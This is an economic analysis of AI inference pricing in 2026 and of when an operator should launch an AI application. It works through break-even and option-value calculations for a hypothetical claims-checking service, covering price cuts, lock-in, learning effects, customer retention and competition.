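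Anthropic's accounts for 2026, published in October in a prospectus for selling shares, make selling below serving cost look unlikely, at least across its business as a whole. *Anthropic's IPO* (Lorica, 2026) reports that in early 2025 the company earned about 40 cents in revenue for every dollar it spent on compute, including training. By the second quarter of 2026 it earned $2.08. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) gives the underlying amounts as $11.6 billion of revenue and $5.6 billion of compute. So even if Anthropic had used all of that compute to serve customers, it would have kept 52% of its revenue after paying for it. The economist Brad DeLong relays a higher estimate from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, which has Anthropic's margin on inference rising from about 38% to over 70% within a year.

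These figures are averages across subscriptions, direct sales and every model the supplier offers, so a supplier can have a healthy average and still sell one model at a loss.

### What lay behind the 2026 price cuts

OpenAI made the year's clearest price cuts, in three steps. *20% price reduction for GPT 5.6 Sol* (VeitB, 2026), a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, relays the company's July and August announcements. *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026) reports the September prices.

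| Model line | Before 30 July | Late August | GPT-6 version, 22 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sol | $5 / $30 | $4 / $20, for three months | $2 / $10 |
| Terra | $2.50 / $15 | $2 / $12 | |
| Luna | $1 / $6 | $0.20 / $1.20 | $0.10 / $0.50 |

*Dollars per million input / output tokens.*

Luna's input price fell tenfold and its output price twelvefold in under two months, and the September model was better than the one it replaced. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 competes at the new Sol price, and Anthropic has held the price of its stronger Opus line steady since at least May.

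OpenAI credited the July price cuts to efficiency. It had used GPT-5.6 to improve the software that runs the model, and reported that one set of changes cut serving costs by 20% and another made token generation more than 15% more efficient. If the two gains compound, a token costs about 30% less to serve (0.8/1.15 ≈ 0.70). That covers the 20% price cut to Terra, but not the 80% cut to Luna. OpenAI can sell Luna at a fifth of its old price without losing money on each token only if serving it before these improvements cost at most 29% of the old price (0.20/0.70), which implies a gross margin of at least 71%.

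So either Luna used to be very profitable, or OpenAI found savings that it did not mention, or it now sells Luna below cost. A 71% margin is plausible, given the SemiAnalysis estimate for Anthropic. In that case, much of the cut came out of OpenAI's margin, so OpenAI cannot repeat it. The August cut to Sol had an expiry date, which is a clearer sign that the low price may not last. An operator should budget for the standard price of any model on promotion, although Sol's standard price stopped mattering to anyone free to switch once the September model came out.

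Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, finds that token prices fell this year while rental prices rose for GPUs, the processors on which most AI models run. He attributes the fall in token prices to cheaper open-weight models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. He thinks AI already costs more to provide than companies can charge for it, and that the shortfall is growing.

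The two price series cannot establish that by themselves, because a supplier's cost per token also depends on how many tokens a GPU produces:

$$\text{supplier's cost per token} = \frac{\text{GPU cost per hour}}{\text{tokens per GPU-hour}}$$

If a GPU rents for $3 an hour and generates three million tokens in that time, a million tokens cost $1. If the rent rises to $4 but better software raises the output to five million tokens, the cost falls to $0.80 per million. Newer chips also lower costs. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the performance of AI chips per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023, which cuts the cost of a given amount of computing by about a third each year. When chips are scarce, however, their owners can keep some of that gain by charging higher rents.

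Scarce compute has already raised Anthropic's costs. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports from the company's amended prospectus of 2 November that revenue rose from $11.6 billion in the second quarter to $17.0 billion in the third, while a $974 million operating profit became a $567 million loss. Anthropic attributed the loss to $5.0 billion of compute rented on short-term commitments, which costs significantly more than similar capacity under its multi-year contracts, and to a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching donations. Without the donation charge, it would have made about $1.4 billion, or 8% of revenue, the same margin as in the second quarter. The expensive compute therefore seems to have kept growth from improving the margin, but it did not push the underlying business into loss.

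PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) argues that the lowest prices on the market are below serving cost and that private lenders are funding the difference. Anthropic can still have healthy margins because it is not the cheapest supplier. On balance, the evidence suggests that most of the decline in mainstream prices is real, but that the very cheapest offers deserve suspicion. Those prices are the most likely to go back up, so an operator whose plan works only at the lowest price is taking a risk.

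### Reasons prices could rise

List prices have risen before. In May 2026, the venture investor Tunguz reviewed three years of them in *The Unsustainable Subsidy* (2026) and found that Google's prices were tripling each year across generations of its models. OpenAI's flagship price had fallen and then risen again, to $5 and $30 for GPT-5.5, and cheap models had also become more expensive. Tunguz thinks suppliers cut prices when they have plenty of cash and want market share, and raise them when cash is tight. He thought all three large suppliers had reached the point of raising prices.

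OpenAI began its cuts about ten weeks later, so this forecast did badly. The higher prices were also for better models, which an operator with a fixed standard often doesn't need. The word "subsidy" fits poorly with Tunguz's own estimate, in another post, that Anthropic earns $50 million for each megawatt of computing capacity that costs it $10–15 million, which implies a gross margin of 70–80%. More worryingly, he puts the same margin at −94% in 2024. Suppliers have therefore sold far below cost within the period that the price histories cover, and discounting probably explains some of the early decline.

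Anthropic, Google and OpenAI charge developers a flat price per token, which the economist Alex Smolin takes as a sign that they are putting growth ahead of profit. TSE's *How should AI be priced?* (2026), an article from the Toulouse School of Economics, presents a model by Smolin and two co-authors in which a supplier earns the most profit by offering a menu of plans, such as a subscription plus a fee per token, or lower rates for customers who commit to a minimum spend. A flat price per token instead maximises the total value created. Smolin's inference is not very strong, because a flat price is also simple to advertise and easy for customers to compare. But if he is right, the end of the growth phase could bring minimum commitments and new fees while the advertised token price stays the same. A small operator would pay more under such terms, even if large customers paid less.

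The suppliers' long contracts for compute could push prices either way. Rijo reports that Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases come to about $895 billion, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure. Tully examined seven large contracts worth $630 billion and found that 70% of that sum cannot be cancelled. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time. If demand disappoints, Anthropic will have paid for capacity it cannot fill, and selling it cheaply will be better than leaving it idle. Operators would then get low prices from a supplier in financial trouble. If demand stays ahead of capacity, Anthropic has little reason to cut prices and may have to keep renting capacity at short notice.

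Gartner (2026), a research firm that advises companies on technology, predicts that running a model with a trillion parameters will cost suppliers over 90% less in 2030 than it did in 2025. It expects the savings to come from better chips, better model designs and better use of capacity. It also expects that suppliers will keep part of the savings and that the computing needed for advanced reasoning will stay scarce.

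A 90% fall in suppliers' costs over five years is 37% a year, slightly slower than the slow forecast for the claims service. If suppliers passed on all of it, the service would break even in about two years. Gartner does not say how much of the saving customers will receive. If their price fell by 45% instead of 90%, the decline would be 11% a year and the service would take more than seven years to break even. Those figures are too pessimistic for an operator that can change models, because Gartner holds model size fixed and much of the historical decline came from smaller models matching larger ones. For an operator that keeps the same model, a large fall in the supplier's cost does not guarantee a large fall in price.

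### How open-weight models limit a price rise

An operator's main protection against higher prices is the ability to switch suppliers. If one host of an open-weight model raises its price well above the cost of serving, another can offer the identical model for less. Hosts have no training costs to recover, so competition keeps their prices close to the serving cost. A closed model that does the same work cannot cost much more without losing customers.

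Two hosts of this kind, Together AI and Fireworks, have each passed $1 billion in annualised revenue, according to Activant Capital's *Inference is Accelerating* (2026). Customers threaten to switch to cheaper models. Matt Rogers, chief executive of Mill, calls this risk "existential and, frankly, escalating" in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). In Smolin's model, a closed supplier responds by cutting prices for customers in the middle, who are the most tempted to switch, while those with the most valuable work stay with premium models. The September cuts fit this fairly well, since they covered OpenAI's mid-priced and cheapest models.

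The operator of the claims service can measure its protection against price increases by including open-weight models in its quarterly test. Suppose the best of them meets the insurers' standard at $1.30 per completed claim. If the present supplier raised its prices by more than 30%, the operator could switch and pay $1.30 per claim, plus the one-off cost of switching. It should check that several independent hosts charge about the same, because a single cheap host may be one of the lender-funded sellers that PitchBook describes, which cannot hold their prices.

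Operators don't have this protection for work that only the strongest closed models can do. If no open-weight model meets the standard at any price, the supplier can charge as much as the work is worth to its customers. An operator that depends on such a supplier also has the most to gain from waiting, since other models may catch up.

A shortage of GPUs weakens the protection even where good open-weight models exist. Competition keeps a host's price near its costs, but all hosts rent or buy GPUs in the same market, so higher rents raise costs for all of them. New supply comes slowly. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, longer than the claims service expects to need to break even at the middle rate. Phillips adds that higher borrowing costs and political opposition to construction are likely to make capacity more expensive.

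A supplier can also withdraw an old model. An operator using a closed model then has to switch to one that is still available, pay its price, and accept any change in token use. Nobody can take back published parameters, but hosts can stop offering a model that few customers want. The operator could then rent GPUs and run the model itself, but at low volumes this usually means paying for hours when the chips sit idle.

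### Recalculating the plan at flat and doubled prices

None of this evidence shows how likely prices are to rise, but the operator can work out how a rise would affect its plan. It should recalculate the plan once with prices staying flat for a year before they begin to fall, and once with prices doubling immediately after launch and then falling.

For the claims service, a doubling is less extreme than it sounds. With the same token use and success rate, a completed claim would cost $2.00 at GPT-5.6 Sol's August promotional price and $2.75 at its standard price.

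The table shows the time to break even and the total loss until then, assuming a million claims a year, smooth price declines and no other running costs.

| Rate of decline | As forecast | Flat for a year first | Doubled at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow (40% a year) | 22 months, $0.46 million | 34 months, $1.06 million | 38 months, $1.87 million |
| Middle (67% a year) | 10 months, $0.21 million | 22 months, $0.81 million | 18 months, $0.87 million |
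| Fast (90% a year) | 5 months, $0.10 million | 17 months, $0.70 million | 8 months, $0.42 million |

A year of flat prices always adds 12 months of delay and $600,000 in losses. The damage from a doubling of prices depends on how quickly they fall afterwards. The delay is ln 2/g years, where g is the yearly fall in the log of the price, so it ranges from under four months at the fast rate to 16 months at the slow one. Because the customer still pays $0.40, the loss on each claim rises from $0.60 to $1.60. If prices doubled and stayed there, the service would lose $1.6 million a year until the operator closed it or charged more.

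An operator that has tested an open-weight alternative can model a smaller shock than the doubling. If it can always switch to the model that costs $1.30 per claim, and that cost then falls at the middle rate, it breaks even after 13 months with a loss of about $390,000, plus the cost of switching. It should still model the doubling as well, because a GPU shortage would make the alternative more expensive too.

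## Comparing an early launch with waiting

Each loss in the last table is the sum of the shortfalls on every claim between launch and break-even. A short formula gives the same totals and leads to a rule for choosing the launch date.

### What it costs to launch today

As before, the operator breaks even after $t^* = \ln(c/v)/g$ years, where c is today's cost per completed task, v is what the operator receives for it and g is the yearly fall in the log of the cost. After t years a task costs $ce^{-gt}$, so until t* the operator loses $ce^{-gt} - v$ on each one. With q tasks a year, the total loss from launch to break-even is

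$$L = q\int_0^{t^*}\left(ce^{-gt} - v\right)dt = q\left[\frac{c-v}{g} - vt^*\right]$$

Up to break-even, the operator spends (c − v)/g and takes in vt* for each task it handles per year. The claims service handles a million claims a year, each with a cost of $1.00 and a receipt of $0.40.

| Fall in cost | g | Break-even | Loss by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13-fold a year | 2.56 | 4.3 months | $91,000 |
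| 5-fold a year | 1.61 | 6.8 months | $145,000 |
| 2-fold a year | 0.69 | 15.9 months | $337,000 |
| 40% a year | 0.51 | 21.6 months | $458,000 |

The thirteenfold rate is Roodman's average, the fivefold rate is the bottom of Gundlach and colleagues' range, and the 40% rate is from Zhu's quality-adjusted index, which is also the slow forecast. The twofold rate is a round number between the 40% and fivefold rates. The calculations below use the fivefold rate unless otherwise noted. This choice favors an early launch, because the middle forecast was only threefold.

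Substituting t* into the loss formula gives

$$L = \frac{q}{g}\left[c - v - v\ln\frac{c}{v}\right]$$

so halving g doubles both the wait and the loss. The average loss on each claim before break-even is about 25 cents at every rate. A slower fall hurts because the operator handles more claims at that loss: 357,000 at the thirteenfold rate and 1.8 million at the slowest.

The gap between what a claim costs and what insurers pay for it affects the total loss more than the rate at which costs fall. If insurers paid $0.70 a claim instead of $0.40, the loss on the first claim would halve, but the total loss would drop from $145,000 to $31,000 because the losses would also end sooner. Ng recommended early deployment for applications that are "marginally" too expensive, and the formula supports that limit.

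Uncertainty about how fast costs fall makes an early launch more expensive on average. An operator that gives the four rates equal weight should expect to lose $258,000, the average of the four losses, compared with $174,000 at the average value of g. Slow rates add more to the loss than fast ones take away, so an operator that budgets for one central rate will set aside too little. At the fast end of the 95% interval around Zhu's estimate, the service breaks even after a year and loses $262,000. At the slow end, it takes more than eight years to break even and loses $2.1 million.

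The formula also assumes that the cost falls smoothly. If it drops only every six months, the service pays $1.00 a claim for the first six months and $0.45 for the next six before it becomes profitable. By then it has lost $324,000, more than twice the loss the formula gives.

However, assuming a million claims a year from the start overstates the loss from launching early, because few new services begin at that volume. If the annual rate rose steadily from zero to a million claims over the first twelve months, the service would handle only about 162,000 claims before break-even and lose about $25,000. A slow start reduces the loss from an early launch, but it probably also reduces what the operator gains by being early.

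The formulas can also include a cost that does not fall with token prices, such as a $0.10 human check on each claim. Subtracting it from v leaves $0.30, which moves break-even from 6.8 months to 9 and raises the loss from $145,000 to $211,000. A $0.30 check would leave $0.10 for the model, moving break-even to 17 months and raising the loss to $416,000. Both figures rise faster than the cost of the check because each added cent takes a larger share of what is left for the model.

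### The best date to launch

Suppose an early launch brings the operator only the claims it processes, and no customers or knowledge that it could not gain by launching later. An operator that launches on the break-even date then earns the same profits from that day on as one that launched months before, and it avoids the earlier loss. A forecast of falling prices, taken alone, is therefore a reason to wait, even though falling prices make the loss from an early launch smaller than it would otherwise be.

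Setting up the service also costs money, which pushes the best date slightly past break-even. Let K be the set-up cost, which the operator pays at launch, r the interest rate and H the date on which the service will close. The value today of launching at date s is

$$W(s) = \int_s^H e^{-rt}q\left(v - ce^{-gt}\right)dt - Ke^{-rs}$$

Setting the derivative with respect to s to zero gives the rule

$$q\left(v - c_s\right) = rK$$

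where $c_s = ce^{-gs}$ is the cost per task on the launch date. Waiting one more day saves a day's interest on the set-up cost and gives up a day's profit. Early on there is no profit to give up, so waiting is better. The operator should launch once the profit has grown to match the interest.

Suppose that setting up the claims service costs $300,000 and the interest rate is 10% a year. The interest is $30,000 a year, or 3 cents a claim, so the operator should launch when the cost of processing a claim falls to $0.37. That happens after 7.4 months, about two and a half weeks after break-even. On the slow forecast, it happens after 23.4 months, compared with 21.6 months for break-even.

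Launching today would pass a standard investment test because it has a positive value. If insurers kept paying $0.40 for five years, launching now would be worth about $690,000 after the set-up cost and early losses, but launching after 7.4 months would be worth about $850,000. *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (McDonald and Siegel, 1982) explains why the standard test fails here. A firm can't make the same investment both today and later, so it has to compare the two and choose the better one. A positive value today shows only that launching now is better than never launching. Founders who show that their application will pay back its early losses still haven't shown that they should launch now rather than later.

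Launching today would therefore leave the claims service about $160,000 worse off than launching on the best date. Operating losses account for $142,000 of this and interest for $18,000, both at today's value. Launching after a full year, more than four months past the best date, would cost it only about $33,000. The early launch costs more because the service starts by losing $50,000 a month, while the profits missed by launching late are still small.

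The operator should pay that $160,000 only for a gain that a later launch could not bring. Even a gain larger than $160,000 does not make today the best date. Let b be the lasting benefit from each year of earlier operation. The rule becomes

$$q\left(v - c_s\right) + b = rK$$

If b is $300,000 a year, launching today is better than waiting 7.4 months, but launching in three months is better than either. By then, the cost has fallen to $0.67, and the operator has avoided processing claims while the cost was highest. Today is the best date only if b is at least $630,000 a year, enough to cover the initial loss rate and the interest. An operator that compares only launching now with launching at break-even can miss better dates in between.

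### Starting the build before the launch

Most applications take months to build, and inference costs fall during that time. If work on the claims service begins now and takes six months, a completed claim will cost about $0.45 when the service is ready. Launching then would lose only about $1,600 before break-even, compared with $145,000 for a service that was ready today. The loss would be about $24,000 if costs fell in the six-monthly steps described above, or about $17,000 if they fell smoothly but each claim also needed a $0.10 check. Many operators that say they are launching ahead of falling prices are in this position, and they stand to lose much more on development than on inference.

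The operator would have to start building about six weeks from now to be ready for the best launch date. Starting today instead costs six weeks' interest on the set-up money, about $3,600, which is a small price for protection against a build that runs late.

| Fall in cost | Cost per claim after six months | Result of launching then |
|---|---|---|
| 13-fold a year | $0.28 | $9,000 of profit already missed |
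| 5-fold a year | $0.45 | $1,600 loss to break-even |
| 2-fold a year | $0.71 | $114,000 loss to break-even |
| 40% a year | $0.77 | $216,000 loss to break-even |

If the cost falls more slowly, the operator can delay launching a finished service. On the slow forecast, holding it back from the sixth month until break-even would cost about $39,000 in interest, far less than the $216,000 loss from running it. Starting the build about a year and a half from now would be cheaper still. But software also becomes outdated while it waits, and the operator may have to redo parts designed around the models of 2026.

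### Waiting to learn whether prices will fall

The comparison so far applies to an operator that knows how quickly inference costs will fall. An operator that does not know this has a second reason to wait, because it can see how costs change before spending money it cannot recover. Economists call this advantage the option value of waiting.

McDonald and Siegel illustrate the idea with a canal through Everglades National Park. A government that postpones the canal can still build it later, but one that builds it cannot restore the park. Building should therefore wait until the benefits exceed the costs by some margin. To find the margin, they assume that the value V of a finished project drifts at a yearly rate α and varies randomly with variance σ², while the cost F of building it is fixed. The firm should invest when

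$$\frac{V}{F} = \frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon - 1}, \qquad \text{where}\quad \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2\varepsilon(\varepsilon-1) + \alpha\varepsilon = r$$

and ε is the root above one. If the value has no upward or downward trend and the variance equals the interest rate, then ε is 2 and the firm should wait until the project is worth twice what it costs. With both at 2%, the right to invest later is worth 25 cents for every dollar of investment cost, even when investing today would earn nothing. The published version, McDonald and Siegel (1986), reaches the same conclusion about waiting for benefits of twice the cost.

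The factor of two depends on the example's assumptions. If competition makes the value shrink by 5% a year, the threshold falls to 1.2. The result also depends on the spending being irreversible. An operator can stop paying for tokens at any time, so the option value applies mostly to costs it cannot recover, such as the $300,000 set-up cost.

That cost makes building ahead riskier than the six-month calculation suggests. Suppose there is an even chance that the cost of a claim falls fivefold a year and an even chance that it stays at $1.00 permanently. An operator that builds now wastes $300,000 if the cost stays flat. One that watches for six months and then builds for six more avoids that waste, but if the cost falls, it launches after a year and misses about $48,000 of profit. Ignoring interest, waiting costs $24,000 on average and saves $150,000. Building now is better only if the chance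 of flat costs is below about 14%. If the build cost $50,000, that threshold would be about 49%, so a less certain forecast can justify a cheaper build.

Watching for six months would not settle the question as clearly as this example assumes, because prices fall in jumps with long gaps between them.

The operator can also start building now and adjust the pace later. Majd and Pindyck (1985), in *Time to Build, Option Value, and Investment Decisions*, study projects that take time to build and earn nothing until they are finished, but whose owners can change the pace of spending as news arrives. They argue that the usual valuation, which treats the spending plan as fixed, is a poor guide to such projects. The claims service is one such project. If the operator spends $50,000 a month and the first quarterly test of cheaper models shows no progress, it can pause with half of the $300,000 unspent.

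*The Timing of New Technology Adoption*, a survey by Hoppe (2002), describes models by the economist Richard Jensen in which a firm collects good and bad signals about a technology and adopts it once the firm's confidence passes a threshold. A firm that can gather and evaluate more information should set a higher threshold, because it learns more by waiting. Cheap quarterly tests therefore strengthen the operator's case for waiting until the results are fairly clear. In Jensen's models, a firm can also start out too optimistic and adopt a technology that never becomes profitable, which fairly describes the main danger of launching on a forecast.

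### When an early start locks the operator in

Launching at 7.4 months is best, assuming the operator gets every later price cut no matter when it launches. Much of the older theory is about machines, whose buyers are stuck with what they bought, and this difference changes the best launch date a great deal.

A half-joking paper from December 1999 gives the simplest version. Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, asked when researchers with a fixed budget should buy a computer for a long calculation. They took Moore's law to mean that the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months. If a calculation would take N months on today's machine, and the researchers wait s months before buying, they finish after

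$$T(s) = s + N \cdot 2^{-s/18}$$

months. Waiting adds to the first term and shrinks the second. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$1 = N\,\frac{\ln 2}{18}\,2^{-s/18} \quad\Rightarrow\quad s^* = t_c\ln\frac{N}{t_c}, \qquad t_c = \frac{18}{\ln 2} \approx 26 \text{ months}$$

Waiting saves time only if a calculation would take more than 26 months on a current machine. In that case, researchers should wait until a new machine could finish it in 26 months. For example, a calculation that would take 41.2 months if started now would take 26 months if started a year later, so it would finish about three months earlier.

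In general, the critical length is 1/g, the time in which the cost falls by a factor of e. At the fivefold rate, that is 7.5 months. Suppose an insurer wants to recheck 750,000 old claims and can spend $50,000 a month, so the job would take 15 months at today's $1.00 a claim. If the insurer had to keep the model it started with, and that model's price never changed, it would finish soonest by waiting 5.2 months before starting, and the work would be done 12.7 months from now. If it can switch to cheaper models along the way, it would finish soonest by starting now, and the work would take 8.2 months. Starting now would cost about $38,000 more than waiting, because the insurer would process some claims at higher prices. The 26-month rule assumes that the operator buys one computer and keeps it, which an operator renting models by the token does not have to do.

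Waiting also relies on a forecast that prices will keep falling. *Simulations* (2012), an article on the pitfalls of computer modelling, repeats the argument for delay but warns that Moore's law is only an extrapolation and will eventually fail. If AI prices stopped falling, an operator that had waited would have lost time, while one that had launched at a loss would keep losing money until it closed the service or raised its price.

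In a 1976 essay, reprinted in his 1983 book as *On technological expectations*, the economic historian Nathan Rosenberg argued that economists studying why firms adopt new technology slowly had neglected expectations of future innovation. Delaying adoption can make sense if buyers expect a technology to improve, even if it would seem irrational were the technology to stay the same. Weiss (1994) tested this idea on firms' adoption decisions in *The Effects of Expectations on Technology Adoption* and found support for it.

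Steelmaking shows how long such delays can last. The basic oxygen furnace, a major advance, dates from 1949, but Hoppe reports that the first large American producer didn't adopt it until 1964. It accounted for only 12% of American steel capacity by 1968 and 80% by 1980. Hoppe cites the economist Ulrich Doraszelski's suggestion that producers were waiting for the furnace to improve. This is plausible because a mill that bought an early furnace couldn't simply exchange it for a better one, but the dates alone don't rule out other reasons for the delay.

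An operator that cannot change models can also face Rosenberg's problem. Suppose an application already costs only $0.30 a task and earns $0.40, with the same volume, set-up cost and interest rate as the claims service. If its operator can always switch to cheaper models, it should launch today, however fast it expects prices to fall. If it had to pay its launch-day cost for ever, it should still launch today if it expects no fall. If it expects prices to fall at the fivefold rate, it should wait about 20 months, until a task costs roughly 2 cents. With the same permanent lock-in, the operator of the claims service should wait 29 months instead of seven. No real contract lasts for ever, so these figures are extreme, but an operator that expects switching to be slow or expensive has good reason to launch later than it would under the simple rule.

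*An Investment Paradox* (1972) describes an extreme case of this reasoning, in which machines improve so fast that a firm may find every year that waiting one more year would be better, and so never buy. The claims service doesn't face this problem because the profit it gives up by waiting rises towards $400,000 a year as inference costs fall, while the interest it saves stays at $30,000. Even with permanent lock-in, the further savings from waiting eventually become too small to justify losing another month's profit.

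Faster progress does not always mean a longer wait. Balcer and Lippman (1984), in *Technological expectations and adoption of improved technology*, studied a firm that expects a series of improvements but does not know when they will come. They showed that the firm should buy once the best available technology is far enough ahead of what it already has. The firm may also buy a technology it turned down earlier, because a long spell without improvements can change its view of what is coming. Kornish (1999), in *On optimal replacement thresholds with technological expectations*, found an error in their proof that faster progress always raises the lead the firm should wait for, and gave a counterexample. For the claims service, faster progress brings the launch forward, because the service cannot make money until prices fall.

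Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, connects these results to AI with a model in which a firm can deploy a system now, wait, or run a limited trial. A firm that deploys now captures only a share ρ (between zero and one) of later improvements, while a firm that waits sees them before paying the sunk cost. In a numerical example with ρ at 0.2, deploying now is worth −0.098 and waiting is worth 0.014. Increasing ρ to 0.8 raises the value of deploying now to 0.358 and leaves the value of waiting unchanged. Faster expected progress can increase the advantage of waiting. With ρ at 0.2, raising the expected level of future technology from 1.8 to 2.4 adds 0.114 to the value of deploying now and 0.146 to the value of waiting.

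Tewari, who works at an investment firm specialising in AI, chose these values for illustration, so they do not show how common either case is. Under the model, an operator considering an early launch should first find out how much of the next price fall it could use without rebuilding the service. An operator with ρ near one can largely ignore the theory of waiting for better machines and use the simple rule. One with a low ρ loses money early on and takes longer to stop losing it.

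All of these calculations leave out competitors. Hoppe describes models in which the cost of adopting a technology falls over time, as it does here, but the first firm to adopt takes business from the second. A firm may therefore do better to adopt earlier than it would without competitors. But Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole showed in 1985 that if neither of two firms can commit to a date, each has a reason to move just before the other, until being first is worth no more than being second. An operator that launches at a loss to get ahead should therefore not count the whole value of its lead as profit, because competitors that see the same opportunity may spend just as much to take it.

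## Finding what an early launch gains that a later one cannot

If costs fall fivefold a year, launching the claims service today instead of at break-even means $145,000 of early losses. An early launch can repay that only through an advantage that an operator starting 6.8 months later would still lack. At a million claims a year, each cent of advantage per claim is worth $10,000 a year, so the early operator needs an advantage of 14.5 cents a claim for one year, or five cents for almost three years.

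### Learning that lowers the application's own costs

Selling below cost can be sound if producing each unit makes later units cheaper. Spence (1981), in *The Learning Curve and Competition*, modelled firms whose unit cost depends on how much they have produced so far. Let c(Q) be the cost of a unit once the firm has made Q of them. A firm that expects to make X units in all, and ignores interest, has a total cost of

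$$\int_0^X c(Q)\,dQ$$

One extra unit, even on the first day, raises this total by c(X), the cost of the last and cheapest unit, so the firm should base its price on that cost from the start. If practice alone could cut the cost of a claim from $1.00 to $0.30, a price of $0.40 might make sense on day one, because every early claim would make later ones cheaper.

The claims service's cost is also falling, but mostly because suppliers are cutting the token price, which they would do whether or not the service launched. The other two parts of the cost per completed task, the number of tokens per attempt and the success rate, may improve as the operator handles more claims. Spence's argument applies only to improvements that come from the operator's own use.

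Those improvements may be worth little. Suppose the operator learns from live claims how to raise the success rate from 80% to 90%, and makes the change at break-even. A rival that launches that day needs another 6.8 months to learn the same thing. Until then, the early operator spends a ninth less on inference than the rival, which saves it about $17,000 over 569,000 claims. The saving is small because falling token prices keep shrinking both companies' inference bills.

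Learning that saves staff time keeps its value better because wages don't fall with token prices. If the team learns from experience which claims can safely skip a human check, and that saves five cents a claim over the same 6.8 months, the head start is worth $28,000. But a service that needs human checks loses more than $145,000 before it breaks even.

An early launch also gives the operator records of failures, which it can use to test every future model. These records are worth no more than the cheapest other way of getting them would cost. If a fault affects one claim in 10,000, the operator has a 95% chance of seeing it at least once in 30,000 claims. Processing that many claims for customers costs $18,000 at today's loss of $0.60 each, while running 30,000 old claims from an insurer's archive once each costs $24,000. Live use therefore saves $6,000 on this kind of data, and the other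 half a million claims before break-even would mostly repeat faults already on record.

An archive can't show how an insurer's staff react to the service's findings, or how claimants write once they know that software reads their letters. An operator needs some live claims to learn this, though probably far fewer than a million a year.

### Customers who stay

An early launch might also win customers that a later one would miss. If each insurer sends 50,000 claims a year, 20 insurers make up the million. Each brings a profit of about $28,000 in the two years after break-even, provided that rivals do not force the price below $0.40. The early launch then pays for itself if it wins six insurers that would not have signed at break-even.

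The result depends on how many of the eight extra insurers stay. All eight would bring $224,000 over the two years. If only three remained at break-even, they would bring $84,000, and the early launch would not have been worth it.

The largest body of data on user retention covers AI models rather than the applications built on them. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) studied more than 100 trillion tokens of use on the OpenRouter marketplace. They grouped each leading model's users by starting month and tracked how many were still active later. Most groups shrank fast. But about 40% of those who started with Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025, or with Gemini 2.5 Pro in June, were still using it in the fifth month, a much higher share than among later starters. Among GPT-4o mini's users, only those who started in its launch month stayed in large numbers.

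Aubakirova and colleagues explain this by fit. A new model is sometimes the first that can do a certain job, and the people who had been waiting for such a model build their systems around it. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick lost their first users as quickly as their later ones. The researchers say this is because neither model was the first to solve a valuable problem. By this reasoning, a claims service might keep its customers if it is the first to check claims properly, but it has less reason to expect that if it is only the first to charge $0.40.

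The researchers formed this hypothesis after seeing which groups of users stayed, and they could not read the prompts. The first users of a model may be more committed developers than those who arrive later, in which case they would have stayed whenever they started.

Two differences suggest that applications keep customers longer than models do. A developer on OpenRouter can change models with very little work, whereas an insurer changing applications has to reconnect its claims system and retrain staff. An application can also replace its model without losing the customer. Someone who dropped GPT-4o mini for a better model counts as a departure in the OpenRouter data, but might have remained a customer of the same application. But an insurer that reviews its suppliers when a contract ends can take away a twentieth of the service's volume in one decision. The operator can get better evidence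 from its own renewal terms and from asking insurers how long they kept the last software they bought for this work.

### Changes in how customers work

Some customers need months to rearrange their work around a new tool. If they can start only once the service is running, an early launch lets the service reach full volume sooner, which can be worth more than anything the operator learns.

*The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives an idea of how disruptive the rearranging can be. It uses Census Bureau surveys of American manufacturers for 2017 and 2021, which predate ChatGPT. Plants that used more AI were at first less productive, held more half-finished stock, bought more robots and shed workers, but growth came later. About half of the productivity loss at older plants came from abandoning management practices that had worked well.

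The delay is milder in office work. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 750 financial executives around the end of 2025 for *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*. The executives reported larger productivity gains from AI than their own revenue and employment figures implied, probably because revenue takes time to arrive. An insurer that cannot yet see the benefit in its accounts is likely to increase its volume slowly.

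Suppose volume climbs steadily from zero to a million claims a year over the first twelve months, whenever the service launches. By the previous calculation, launching today loses only $25,000 in this case. After break-even, a service launched today has built up more volume than one launched on that date, and the extra claims earn about $68,000. Launching today therefore earns $43,000 more than waiting for break-even.

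An intermediate launch date is better still. If volume takes a year to reach its full level, the operator should launch when its expected profit over the next twelve months, calculated at full volume, just covers the interest on its set-up cost. For the claims service, with a $300,000 set-up cost and 10% interest, that happens a little over two months from now, when a claim costs about $0.73. The earlier rule, which assumed full volume from the first day, gave 7.4 months.

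This gain depends on costs falling fast. If they fell by 40% a year, launching today with the same climb would lose $232,000 before break-even and earn only about $30,000 extra afterwards. The gain also disappears if insurers can make the changes before the service is fully open. They can connect systems, agree terms and train staff while the operator is still building. A trial on 2% of claims might start the rest of the process, and at full-volume rates it would lose about $2,900 by break-even. Before counting this gain, the operator should ask its first insurers which changes they cannot start without a live service.

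The profit from faster growth overlaps with the profit from extra customers, so an operator that estimates both could count the same insurer's claims twice.

### Racing a rival

As the previous section mentioned, a race to be first can use up the gain from being first. Fudenberg and Tirole (1985) derived this for two firms in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, and Steg (2016) sets out their model in detail in *On Preemption in Discrete and Continuous Time*. The cost of adopting a technology falls over time, and the first firm to adopt gains more than the second. At first, adoption is so expensive that a firm does better by letting its rival go first. After a certain date, T₁, leading is more profitable than following, and the profit from leading keeps rising for a while as the cost falls.

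A firm that was sure of being first would wait until that profit peaked. Because neither firm can be sure, each tries to adopt just before the other, which brings the date forward to T₁. The leader then earns no more than the follower, because adopting too soon cancels out the gain from being first.

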